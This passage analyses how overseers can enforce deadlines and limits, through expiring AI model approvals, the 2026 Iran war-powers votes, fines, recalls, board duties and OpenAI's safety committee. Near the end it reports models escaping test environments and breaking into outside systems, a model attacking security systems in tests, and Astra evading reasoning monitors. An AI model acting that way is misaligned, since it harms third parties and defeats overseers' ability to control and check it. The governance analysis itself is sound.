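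But a partial renewal can also make temporary powers permanent, as happened with 14 provisions of the PATRIOT Act in 2006. Overseers can avoid this by agreeing beforehand that any part they renew gets a new expiry date. Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority for extensions, which would offset people's tendency to favor whatever is already in place.

### Approvals that expire

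Drug regulators already issue approvals with expiry dates. The EU can authorize a promising drug for one year before all the evidence is in, and the maker has to apply each year to renew the authorization. The American equivalent has no expiry date. In 2019 a large trial found that Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, didn't work, but the Food and Drug Administration had to bring a case to withdraw its approval, which remained in place until April 2023.

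The European system should have been much faster, but it wasn't for Translarna, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease. The EU's expert committee recommended against renewal in September 2023. The company contested the decision, families who had no good alternative objected, and the European Commission did not end the authorization until March 2025. Under EU rules, a drug stays authorized while its renewal is under consideration, so the annual deadline passed without effect.

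A board or regulator could similarly approve a hosted AI model for six months. Renewal would depend on evidence unavailable before release, such as how often users got around the safeguards, which incidents staff had logged, and whether the company had fixed the problems it promised to fix. To avoid the weakness in the EU rule, the board or regulator could let existing customers keep their access while a renewal was pending but bar the company from adding new ones, so that managers would want a quick decision. OpenAI's six-month check on its safety reports comes fairly close to this, but a late or skipped update does not end the company's permission to run the model.

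*Staged access* means opening a model to a small group first and requiring a fresh decision before each larger one. It is easier to enforce than an expiry date because nobody has to lose access. If the overseers don't act, 20 security teams keep the model and the public keeps waiting, as it did for GPT-5.6. But if six months of existence is enough to make people favor a policy, as in the interrogation experiment, a short trial with partners will probably make directors favor a wider release, whether or not it has produced evidence of safety. Before each stage, the company should have to write down what result would keep it from moving to the next.

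Expiring exemptions are probably the easiest of these rules to adopt. Under the EU's AI Act, general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, unless lawmakers extend the exemption. By contrast, OpenAI's framework sets no date for restoring safeguards that the company has lowered in response to a rival's release. A 90-day limit would make managers check whether the rival's model was still available and poorly protected.

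None of this works for published weights, so the decision to publish has to be right the first time.

### When users depend on the model

An expiring approval puts little pressure on a company if everyone knows the overseers are too afraid to let it lapse. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many people had grown attached to, with GPT-5. After users protested, the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A part-time board may find it even harder than OpenAI did to keep a popular model withdrawn.

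But OpenAI did retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. The company reported that only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Some of them were very upset. Most customers need a good model rather than one particular version, and developers routinely retire old versions.

An example with invented figures shows why it matters what happens when an approval lapses. Suppose the company has left a weakness unfixed, and renewing the approval anyway would cause $30 million of expected harm before the next review. Suppose also that a lapse would cut off the model and cost each user $3 in disrupted work. With 2 million users, a lapse would cost $6 million, and the overseers could sensibly refuse to renew. With more than 10 million users, a lapse would cost more than renewing, and the company would know the overseers were bluffing if they threatened to refuse.

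If users instead switched back to the previous approved version, at a cost of 30 cents each, the threat would remain believable up to 100 million users. The company would still lose customers who wanted the newest model, so it would have a reason to fix the weakness. These figures assume that the harm stays the same however many people use the model, as it might if the main danger were one skilled attacker. If the harm grew in proportion to the number of users, dependence would not weaken the threat.

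To fall back to an older version, the company has to keep enough chips available to run it, and the older model may have weaknesses that the new one fixed. Overseers should therefore choose the fallback when they first approve a model, and have the company test it by switching a small share of users over for a day. If the company cannot pass that test, it has let its users become too dependent on a model that has only temporary permission, and the overseers need to know this well before the permission expires.

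## Attaching a consequence to a missed deadline

Suppose December 31 passes without a vote, and the apartment manager books a contractor for January 4 anyway. His authority has formally ended, but he may still have the tree cut down. That depends on whether the treasurer refuses to pay, whether a judge hears a resident's complaint in time, and how much the manager minds being unpopular.

The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to stop unauthorized fighting after 60 days but similarly sets no penalty for continuing. In 2026 a president continued a large war past that deadline, and both houses of Congress directed him to stop.

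### The Iran war passes its deadline

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Donald Trump reported the attack to Congress on March 2, which made May 1 the deadline. He announced a ceasefire on April 7, and on May 1 he wrote to Congress that the deadline didn't apply because the hostilities had "terminated". But PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) noted that he suggested in the same letter that the war might be far from over.

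In the letter, Trump acknowledged that hostilities had begun on February 28. Presidents usually avoid this admission, and Anderson points out that by making it Trump gave up the familiar argument that the 60 days had never started. His position therefore depended entirely on the ceasefire. A ceasefire that holds is a good reason to stop counting the days, but the US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and on April 19 it fired on and seized an Iranian ship. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* adds that the Supreme Court treated a blockade as proof of war in the 1860s, and that Trump told a Florida audience "We're in a war" on the day of the letter.

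Opponents in Congress kept forcing votes, and the margins were narrow throughout.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | House | Concurrent resolution | Failed, 213–214 |
| April 30 | Senate | Joint resolution | Failed, 47–50 |
| May 19 | Senate | Joint resolution | Moved out of committee, 50–47 |
| June 3 | House | Concurrent resolution | Passed, 215–208 |
| June 23 | Senate | The same concurrent resolution | Passed, 50–48 |
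| Mid-September | House | A later resolution | Passed, 220–204 |
| September 24 | Senate | A later resolution | Failed, 49–50 |

*US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that the June resolution was the first of its kind to pass both houses since 1973. A White House official dismissed it, saying it had no force of law and had passed only because two Republicans were absent.

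The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but Trump later declared the ceasefire over and resumed the bombing, according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*. In July the House adopted a second measure against the war and the Senate rejected one (CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*). The House voted against the war a third time in September (Arab News' *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026)). About nine days later, a measure fell just short in the Senate despite the support of one more Republican (CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*). In late November the two countries were still exchanging strikes and the blockade remained in place, though ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) noted that the fighting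 had not returned to its early intensity.

### Why the June vote did not bind the president

The answer goes back to the immigration case of Jagdish Chadha, who came to the United States from Kenya on a student visa and stayed after it expired. An immigration judge let him remain, but the law allowed either house of Congress to cancel such decisions, and in 1975 the House canceled this one. The Supreme Court sided with Chadha in 1983.

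In *INS v. Chadha*, the Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and then presenting it to the president to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but isn't presented to the president. Two weeks later the Court let stand a ruling against a legislative veto that required the approval of both houses, so passing both houses probably doesn't make the Iran resolution binding.

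No court has applied *Chadha* to the War Powers Resolution itself. The law professor Michael Glennon has argued that war is different, because the Constitution gives Congress its own power over it. Just Security's writers mention his argument with some sympathy but doubt that the current Supreme Court would accept it.

A joint resolution would have had the force of law, but Trump could have vetoed it. With the same turnout as in the June votes, opponents would have needed 66 senators and 282 representatives to override him, but they had 50 senators and 215 representatives.

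The House used the weaker measure because of its own rules. Anderson (2026) explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that after *Chadha* the Senate created a fast track for joint resolutions on withdrawing troops, while the House kept only its 1973 fast track for concurrent resolutions. A House member who wants to force a vote against the Speaker's wishes therefore has to use a concurrent resolution, which probably can't bind the president. Anyone copying this design should check that overseers can get a quick vote on a measure that can stop the action.

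The resolution may still matter in court. Presidents defend unauthorized wars partly by arguing that Congress has accepted them in the past, and Anderson argues that a vote by both houses is clear evidence that Congress has not accepted this one. Justice Jackson wrote in 1952 that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress, and he didn't limit that will to what Congress had expressed in statutes.

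### Whether the law has any force

When the 60-day limit expired on May 1, the administration offered a weak excuse, and no court or official made it stop. Anderson accepts that the limit isn't a hard stop but thinks it constrains the president later. As a war goes on, it harms more people who might be able to sue, and the president needs more money from Congress. Missing the deadline also gives members of the president's own party a respectable reason to break with him.

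Susan Collins, a Republican senator, switched sides in the April 30 vote and gave the 60-day limit as her reason, which is direct evidence for the last point. A single senator matters when the votes are this close. But Anderson lists other reasons Republicans moved, including the war's unpopularity and Trump-backed challengers' success against sitting Republicans in primaries. The deadline seems to have given some members an occasion to do what they were already inclined to do.

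His view also fits the fighting after April, since an administration worried about courts and Congress would avoid returning to a full-scale campaign. But an administration that was negotiating with Iran or running short of missile interceptors would have done the same. The ceasefire came more than three weeks before the deadline, so the law probably did little to bring it about.

I expect delayed pressure of this kind to be even less effective against an AI company. A war that lasts nine months needs new money from Congress, but in that time a company may have released a model, earned most of what it will ever earn from it, and replaced it.

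### Asking a court to enforce the deadline

Anyone who sues over a war has to show *standing*, which means a concrete injury of their own that a court could remedy. Individual members of Congress almost certainly fail this test, because a president who bypasses Congress injures the institution rather than its individual members. In 1999, 31 members of the House sued Bill Clinton over Kosovo. An appeals court rejected the case for lack of standing in February 2000, eight months after the bombing ended.

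Soldiers have the best claim to sue, since an unlawful war could kill them, but few professional soldiers want to sue their commander in chief. The Pentagon could also end a case by reassigning the person who brought it. Anderson suggests that states might also be able to sue. Universities in California and Virginia may have to refund tuition to students whom the military calls up, a small but measurable injury. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* also mentions the idea that Congress could pass a concurrent resolution authorizing a lawsuit on its own behalf. Such a resolution would avoid both the filibuster and the veto.

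Judges have also avoided these cases by calling them *political questions*, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The Supreme Court limited this practice in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). A statute let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" printed in their passports as their birthplace, and the State Department refused to do it. The Court ruled that it is a judge's job, even in foreign affairs, to decide whether a statute is valid and whether an official has broken it. The 60-day limit is also set by statute, so the same reasoning could apply. But a plaintiff who gets a hearing can still lose. When the passport case returned to the Court in 2015, the president won because the justices held that he alone can decide which foreign governments to recognize.

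The closest a court has come to stopping a war was in July 1973, when a member of Congress and several Air Force officers persuaded a federal judge in Brooklyn that the bombing of Cambodia was illegal. A higher court suspended the judge's order. Justice William Douglas reinstated it on August 4, but his colleagues overruled him within hours. The bombing ended eleven days later, though not because of the lawsuit.

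### Cutting off the money

In June 1973 Congress attached a ban on funding the bombing of Cambodia to a spending bill. Richard Nixon, who wanted to continue the bombing, vetoed the bill, and the House failed to override him. But the government's financial year ended on June 30, and the Senate's leaders threatened to attach the ban to every bill Nixon needed. He accepted a compromise that gave him about six more weeks before the money ended on August 15, and the bombing stopped that day.

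Somalia is usually the next example, but it is a weaker one. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, Clinton promised to bring the troops home by March 31, 1994. Congress then barred most spending on the operation after that date. The troops left a few days early. The ban made it harder for Clinton to change his mind, but he had already chosen the date.

A funding ban has an advantage over the 60-day limit because it applies to the people who sign the payments. Under the Antideficiency Act, an official who knowingly spends money that Congress has not provided commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Prosecutors have rarely used the law, but a Pentagon accountant can cite it when refusing a payment, much as a CIA lawyer can ask for a signed finding.

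Trump also needed money, and the day after the Senate's vote in June 2026, his administration asked Congress for $88 billion. This is mostly remembered as the war request, although it also covered Ebola and aid to farmers (CBS News' *Trump administration asks Congress for $88 billion in supplemental funding*). Congress then faced a December 11 deadline to keep the whole government funded. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine proposed adding a ban on paying for offensive operations against Iran, including the blockade. According to Abraham's *Democrats reluctant to risk US shutdown over Iran war funding*, the ban would cover money the Pentagon already has as well as new money, which would close a loophole.

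Democrats had just won control of both houses on a promise to end the war, but in early December many of them resisted cutting off its funding. Senator Peter Welch said a shutdown would hurt ordinary people and wouldn't end the war. Mesa reports in *Democrats Resist Defunding Iran War in December Showdown* that Senator Ruben Gallego predicted Trump would "still be able to move money around". Rosa DeLauro, who was about to take over the House spending committee, said any cutoff had to wait until January. Nicastro (2026) objects in *The Democrats Prepare to Cave on Iran* that Congress didn't have to wait, because it can pass funding restrictions outside the annual defense bill.

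Waiting gives the Democrats control of the agenda, but a temporary funding bill that runs until March would pay for the war in the meantime, and Trump could veto a cutoff in January as easily as in December. The threat to cut off funding is weak because Congress has tied money for the war to money for the rest of the government. If refusing to fund the war means closing national parks and leaving civil servants unpaid at Christmas, many members who oppose the war will vote to fund it.

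Under bills introduced in 2021 and 2022, money for unauthorized offensive operations would stop without a vote, and a president acting in self-defense would have 20 days instead of 60. Former government lawyers writing in Just Security support this and offer some evidence that it leaves room for emergencies. They looked at nearly 40 operations that presidents had reported as rescues, responses to threats or the protection of Americans, and found that 30 ended within two days. Most of the others were wars that Congress had authorized, or that a president claimed it had. A short limit would therefore rarely interrupt a rescue, but Trump would surely veto a bill that imposed one.

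### Relying on politics instead

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule had already argued for deferring to presidents in emergencies. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they went further and argued that laws such as the War Powers Resolution don't restrain presidents and can't be repaired, because legislators and judges will always be slower and less informed. They thought politics, rather than law, keeps presidents from becoming dictators, because presidents need public support, want their party to win elections, and have to persuade a suspicious public that they can be trusted.

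Several legal scholars replied that the two can't be neatly separated. Richard Pildes, in *Law and the President* (2012), argued that breaking the law itself damages a president politically, because voters and allies treat it as a sign that the president can't be trusted with power. Saikrishna Prakash and Michael Ramsey, in *The Goldilocks Executive* (2012), pointed out that presidents obey many statutes they dislike and depend on Congress for money and most of their domestic powers. Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department lawyer, described in *Power and Constraint* (2012) how government lawyers, inspectors general, reporters and judges forced changes to counterterrorism programs after 2001.

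The Iran war supports Posner and Vermeule's criticism of the statute much better than it supports their confidence in politics. In June only one American in four thought the war had been worth its costs, and in November Trump's party lost both houses, but the war went on. Anderson (2026) explains in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that even the new majorities will lack the votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto. Public opinion may still have kept the war smaller than it would otherwise have been.

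Part of the reason is that Trump can't run for president again, so the voters' punishment fell mainly on other Republicans. But Collins's vote is roughly what Pildes would predict, because a legal deadline changed the politics of supporting the war.

Politics is probably a weaker restraint on an AI company, since the public doesn't elect its managers. Customers can leave, but most care whether the model works, not whether the board saw the test results first.

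### California's law and the complaint about Astra

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

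The EU's AI Act uses some of the same tools but gives officials much more power.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about a model | Public report by the time of release | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it |
| Notice of a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
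| Power to stop a model | None in this law | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California defines a *critical safety incident* narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if a model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the law's strict deadline would not apply to the break-in, even though there is a lot to learn from it.

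Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, so watchdog groups have to persuade that office to act. The Midas Project, which had already accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, also complained about the release of Astra. OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical without first updating its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has responded publicly that it held back training and released the model only after meeting new security requirements.

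That is a fairly good defense of how carefully OpenAI behaved. It answers the complaint less convincingly, because SB 53 is supposed to let outsiders compare what a company did with what it had promised beforehand. Requirements that a company writes while the model is waiting for release are closer to a retroactive finding than to a rule.

OpenAI may have a stronger legal defense than the one it gave in public. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, so breaking a promise in the older document might not break the law unless the company had made misleading statements about it. A company can also change its framework and take up to 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Managers in a hurry could use those 30 days to release a model under rules that nobody outside the company has read.

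### What the EU can now do

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine companies that refuse to cooperate. Notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold doesn't start a waiting period, so a developer can release the model the same week.

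On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their models got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The legal dispute will probably be about whether the Act covers the tests in question, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think the exemption applies.

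The other side has two good arguments. First, the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and a model that has broken into a real company's servers is no longer in a laboratory, whatever its developer intended. Second, the Commission has said in its guidelines that regulation of a model begins with its main training run. If the companies win, European law will hardly apply to a dangerous model until someone sells it, so most internal use would not be covered.

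Enforcement may also be too slow. The Commission opened a formal investigation of the social network X under a different law in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. An AI company might replace its best model several times during a case that long.

### When a fine is worth paying

A fine deters a company if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is more than the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company has revenue of $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day. It skips a two-week review to release a new model early, which raises its revenue by 2% for those two weeks. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the company gains about $23 million.

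| | Size of fine | Chance of paying at which breaking the rule stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | Never |
| EU maximum | $900 million | 2.6% |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | $90 million | 26% |

California's fine can't deter this company, even if the company is sure it will have to pay, because the early release would earn back the fine in about 15 hours. The state could try to count each broken commitment as a separate violation, but it would need 23 of them to cancel the gain. The EU's maximum fine is easily large enough to do so, but regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company that expects to pay a tenth of it after a long dispute might reasonably take the risk.

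New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation, which would change this calculation very little.

A small fine can make lateness more common. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled at the six centers that introduced a small fine, and they stayed high after the fine ended. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty and started treating the fine as the price of a service. Guilt has less influence on a company's decisions than on a parent's, but employees do feel it, and a manager could tell a worried engineer that the company has budgeted for the fine.

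The figures leave out embarrassment, lawsuits and the risk of stricter laws, which probably worry companies more than $1 million does. They also leave out the revenue lost if a product is shut down. If one model brought in a fifth of this company's revenue, an 18-day shutdown like the one Anthropic faced over Fable would cost it nearly $300 million, with losses beginning the night of the shutdown.

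### Undoing a release

A company that has to withdraw a model until it completes a skipped review loses most of what it gained by skipping the review. Italy came close to this in 2023. On March 30 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service on April 28 after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The order led to these changes in four weeks, while the authority's €15 million fine came only in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

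Restricting access to a model is often better than withdrawing it, because withdrawal also punishes customers who did nothing wrong. Officials could let security teams and hospitals keep using the model while closing it to new customers and the general public, which is roughly how Mythos 5 returned in June. But a company can do this only if it knows who its users are. Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign, so overseers should ask before a release whether the company can cut off one group of users without cutting off the rest.

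A government that buys AI can also suspend its contracts. In 2003 the US Air Force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of a competitor's documents while bidding for rocket launches. Without needing a court ruling, it took away seven launches worth about $1 billion and barred three Boeing units from new government contracts, a ban that lasted 20 months. For a company with large government customers, suspension is a more serious threat than SB 53. It is also easier to abuse, because an agency can suspend a supplier it is quarreling with and claim the reason is safety. The rule should therefore name the missed step that allows a suspension, and the suspension should end when the company completes that step.

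None of these remedies fully reverses a deployment. The company keeps what it learned from users, attackers keep anything they stole, and competitors may have rushed out their own models. But withdrawing a hosted model does at least end the use that overseers never approved.

An order to stop a service doesn't withdraw model weights that the company has already published. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after its chatbot had become one of the most popular apps in the world. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, under a license that let anyone copy, change and sell it, and American companies were soon running their own versions. Italy could restrict DeepSeek's service, but it had no practical way to recall the model.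 A regulator can fine a company for publishing weights without approval, and the fine may discourage the next company, but it has to be large enough to deter that company before it publishes.

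## Equipping a board to refuse or delay

A board can refuse a release before people start using a model, whereas fines and recalls come afterward. It can do this without suing anyone or waiting for a new law, because the company's managers act on the board's authority. But most directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year, and hear about a model from the managers who want to release it. When those managers are in a hurry, the board's formal power is of little use unless the directors know enough to object.

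### Directors' duties when time is short

On Saturday, September 20, 1980, the directors of Trans Union, a Chicago railcar-leasing company, met for about two hours and agreed to sell the company. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, had suggested the price of $55 a share to the buyer, and he explained the deal to the board in 20 minutes. The buyer wanted an answer by Sunday evening. The directors had no study of what the company was worth and hadn't seen the merger agreement. Van Gorkom hadn't read it either when he signed it that night at the opera.

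In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 3 to 2 that the directors had been grossly negligent. They had acted so quickly "without the exigency of a crisis or emergency", since the only deadline was the buyer's. The case settled for $23.5 million. Many business lawyers thought the ruling was a mistake, because the directors were experienced and the price was 48% above the last market price. A board that waits for a consultant's report can also lose a good offer.

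Delaware law governs most large American companies. Since 1986, the state has let companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have adopted one. A judge can still block a careless merger before it closes, but directors who approve something too fast will rarely have to pay damages themselves.

The clause doesn't protect directors who act in bad faith, and shareholders later used that exception to sue. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries infected people with listeria, and three died. Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead, because directors have to make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk that is central to the business. Two years later a Delaware judge applied the same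 reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety either. That case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

Under these rulings, a board that never asked about its models' dangerous abilities would risk liability, but the risk is much lower for a board that asks, gets a thin answer and lets the release go ahead. Directors who receive regular safety reports have probably met the duty even if they judge the reports badly, and Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. The law also requires a board to vote on a merger but not on a product launch, so managers can release a model without asking the board.

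Boeing's board set up a safety committee in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it. This shows that a company with a safety committee can still miss a serious error, though one failure doesn't prove that the committee was useless.

Only the company and its shareholders can bring these lawsuits, not the people harmed by a product. OpenAI and Anthropic are *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. But to sue to enforce that duty, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, which is unlisted, was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. At that valuation,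 a 2% stake would be worth about $28 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can act on behalf of the charity that controls OpenAI, so their agreements with the company matter more than the threat of a shareholder lawsuit.

### How hurry affects a group's judgment

A board is useful partly because its members know different things, but groups are bad at combining what their members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers told each member about only some of that candidate's strengths, 18% did, although the members of each group still had all the facts between them.

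Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups in which each member had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all of them.

Most of these experiments didn't vary the time available, but they suggest why time matters. In the 1990s, James Larson and colleagues found that groups, including teams of doctors, tend to discuss facts everyone knows before facts only one member knows. Ending a discussion early would therefore tend to leave out the information the group most needed.

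In a study by Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster (1991), groups of Israeli scouts were choosing where to hold a work camp, and one member, who was secretly helping the researchers, argued for an unpopular location. The others thought less of him if he did this close to the deadline than if he did it early on. A director who reads the test results on the way to the meeting and finds a problem will have to raise it late, when the other directors are more likely to hold it against them.

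Janice Kelly and Steven Karau reported in *Group Decision Making* (1999) that time pressure could help or hurt a group's decision, depending largely on what its members preferred beforehand. They gave three-person groups different amounts of time to choose which of two drugs a company should sell. Pressure may therefore hurt the decision of a board whose members have heard only management's case before they meet.

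Research on experts is also mixed. Dalal ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) asked hospital residents in Saudi Arabia to diagnose written cases, and those under time pressure made 37% more errors. But when Geoffrey Norman and colleagues (2014) told some Canadian residents to work quickly and others to be careful, both groups got about 45% of their cases right. Being told to work quickly may create much less pressure than a real deadline. Experienced doctors can also recognize a disease they have seen many times, whereas no director had seen a model with Astra's hacking ability before Astra.

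Unlike the groups in these experiments, real boards can adjourn, call in an adviser and read for a week before they meet, and their members know each other. These differences should help them. The experiments support giving directors the evidence early and asking each of them for an opinion before the discussion starts, but they don't show whether directors need three days or ten.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five directors independently has a 30% chance of noticing a serious gap in the evidence after reading it. If all five read it, the chance that at least one notices is 83%. If the papers arrive the night before and only two directors finish reading them, the chance falls to 51%, and whoever notices still has to persuade colleagues who haven't read the relevant page.

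### Why the 2023 dismissal didn't last

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do it and had reasons, including how they had learned about ChatGPT. By Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

The directors controlled the nonprofit but not the staff or computing power that the company needed to operate. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave if Altman didn't return, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire the employees. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company that could no longer operate.

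They also prepared badly. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The directors gave employees no specific example of Altman's conduct, although Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, had written a 52-page memo about it. Sutskever testified in 2025 that the process had been rushed and that the board was inexperienced. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI and found in 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, but without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that concerns about product safety had not driven their decision.

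In effect, the directors tried a fait accompli of their own. It failed because their opponents could reverse it in five days, and the employees, the investors and Microsoft all wanted it reversed.

Dismissing the chief executive is far too drastic a response to most disputed releases. A board that wants two more weeks of testing needs the power to delay a release, which employees would accept, since very few engineers would resign over a two-week delay. The board should also have its evidence written down so that it can explain the delay to staff on the day it is announced.

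### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee included Altman when it was formed in May 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. He left the committee that September, when Kolter became chair. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee had authority to delay a release until managers had dealt with its concerns, and "company leadership" would brief it on each major model's safety tests.

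When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two attorneys general made the committee a central part of their agreements with the company. It now has several powers:

- It oversees safety and security in both the development and the release of models.
- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release.
- It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, although OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what "safety and security" covers.
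- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but can attend every meeting of the company's board and see what that board learns about safety.

The company's own directors also have to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions.

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he wouldn't say whether it ever had. Six months later he testified about two formal delays and others caused by requests for data, and said nobody had pushed back.

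This is the best public evidence that a board committee has slowed an AI company down, though the details are still secret. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because it asked for a few days and they had time to spare.

Not For Private Gain raises doubts about whether the committee could win a harder argument. The committee has no known staff of its own, although the agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can halt a release.

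The two boards also share directors. In July 2026 OpenAI added two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A shared director has the advantage of hearing about business plans early, but may also have to delay a product as a member of one board and then explain the lost revenue to the other.

The third doubt concerns Astra, because the committee had no finished standard to hold managers to while they prepared the release.

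OpenAI has since strengthened the committee's membership. On September 9, six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback, and later founded an organization that studies whether models could endanger the people who make them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and that outsiders should judge companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

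A member with those views and that training will probably ask better questions than most directors could. His appointment also met, about six weeks before the deadline, the attorneys general's requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the company's board too. The committee also still needs staff, because one expert can't read every test log.

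### Who decided to release Astra

Nearly four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra's hacking ability and the model's release. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee followed the evidence throughout that time or received the finished case two days before the launch.

The evidence was hard to weigh. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But the OpenAI safety overview reported that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which automated monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

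So Astra behaved better than its predecessor but would be harder to catch if it behaved badly. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much to rely on the tests, a judgment that can't be settled by a test score. A board committee with no financial stake in the launch is well placed to make it.

OpenAI publicly justified the release by saying "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither its September 1 account nor its safety overview mentioned the committee. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the final decision on releases such as Astra and adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents. The committee may have questioned managers closely for a month and been satisfied. If so,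 OpenAI could help its case by publishing the dates when the committee received the results and made its decision.

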